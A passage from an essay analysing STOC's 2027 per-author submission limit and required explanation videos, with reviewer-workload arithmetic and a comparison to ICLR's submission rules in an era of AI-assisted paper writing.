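The remaining option is to reduce *V*, the number of items that arrive. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying this for its 2027 meeting by limiting each author to five submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its committee of 99 expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules.

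STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, slightly above the top of that range. That is about 17 papers for each member of a 99-person committee, compared with about eight if there were 800 papers. These figures count each paper once, though a paper normally needs more than one reader. If the committee has no more hours than before, the time per paper falls by 52%, about as much as a patent examiner's time falls between GS-7 and GS-14. Outside reviewers and AI tools may make up some of the difference, and the rules allow reviewers to use AI to support their own judgement.

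A limit on each author does not limit the total. As few as 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking the rule. We can't tell from the list how many papers the limit prevented. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows most authors 20 papers but sets a stricter limit of one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. According to STOC, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before.

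STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. Watching every video once would take each committee member about six to eight hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch the videos, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could save many hours on papers whose authors do not understand them. It could also lead reviewers to reject a correct and important result because its author explains it badly. A fluent talk also does not guarantee that the proof is right.
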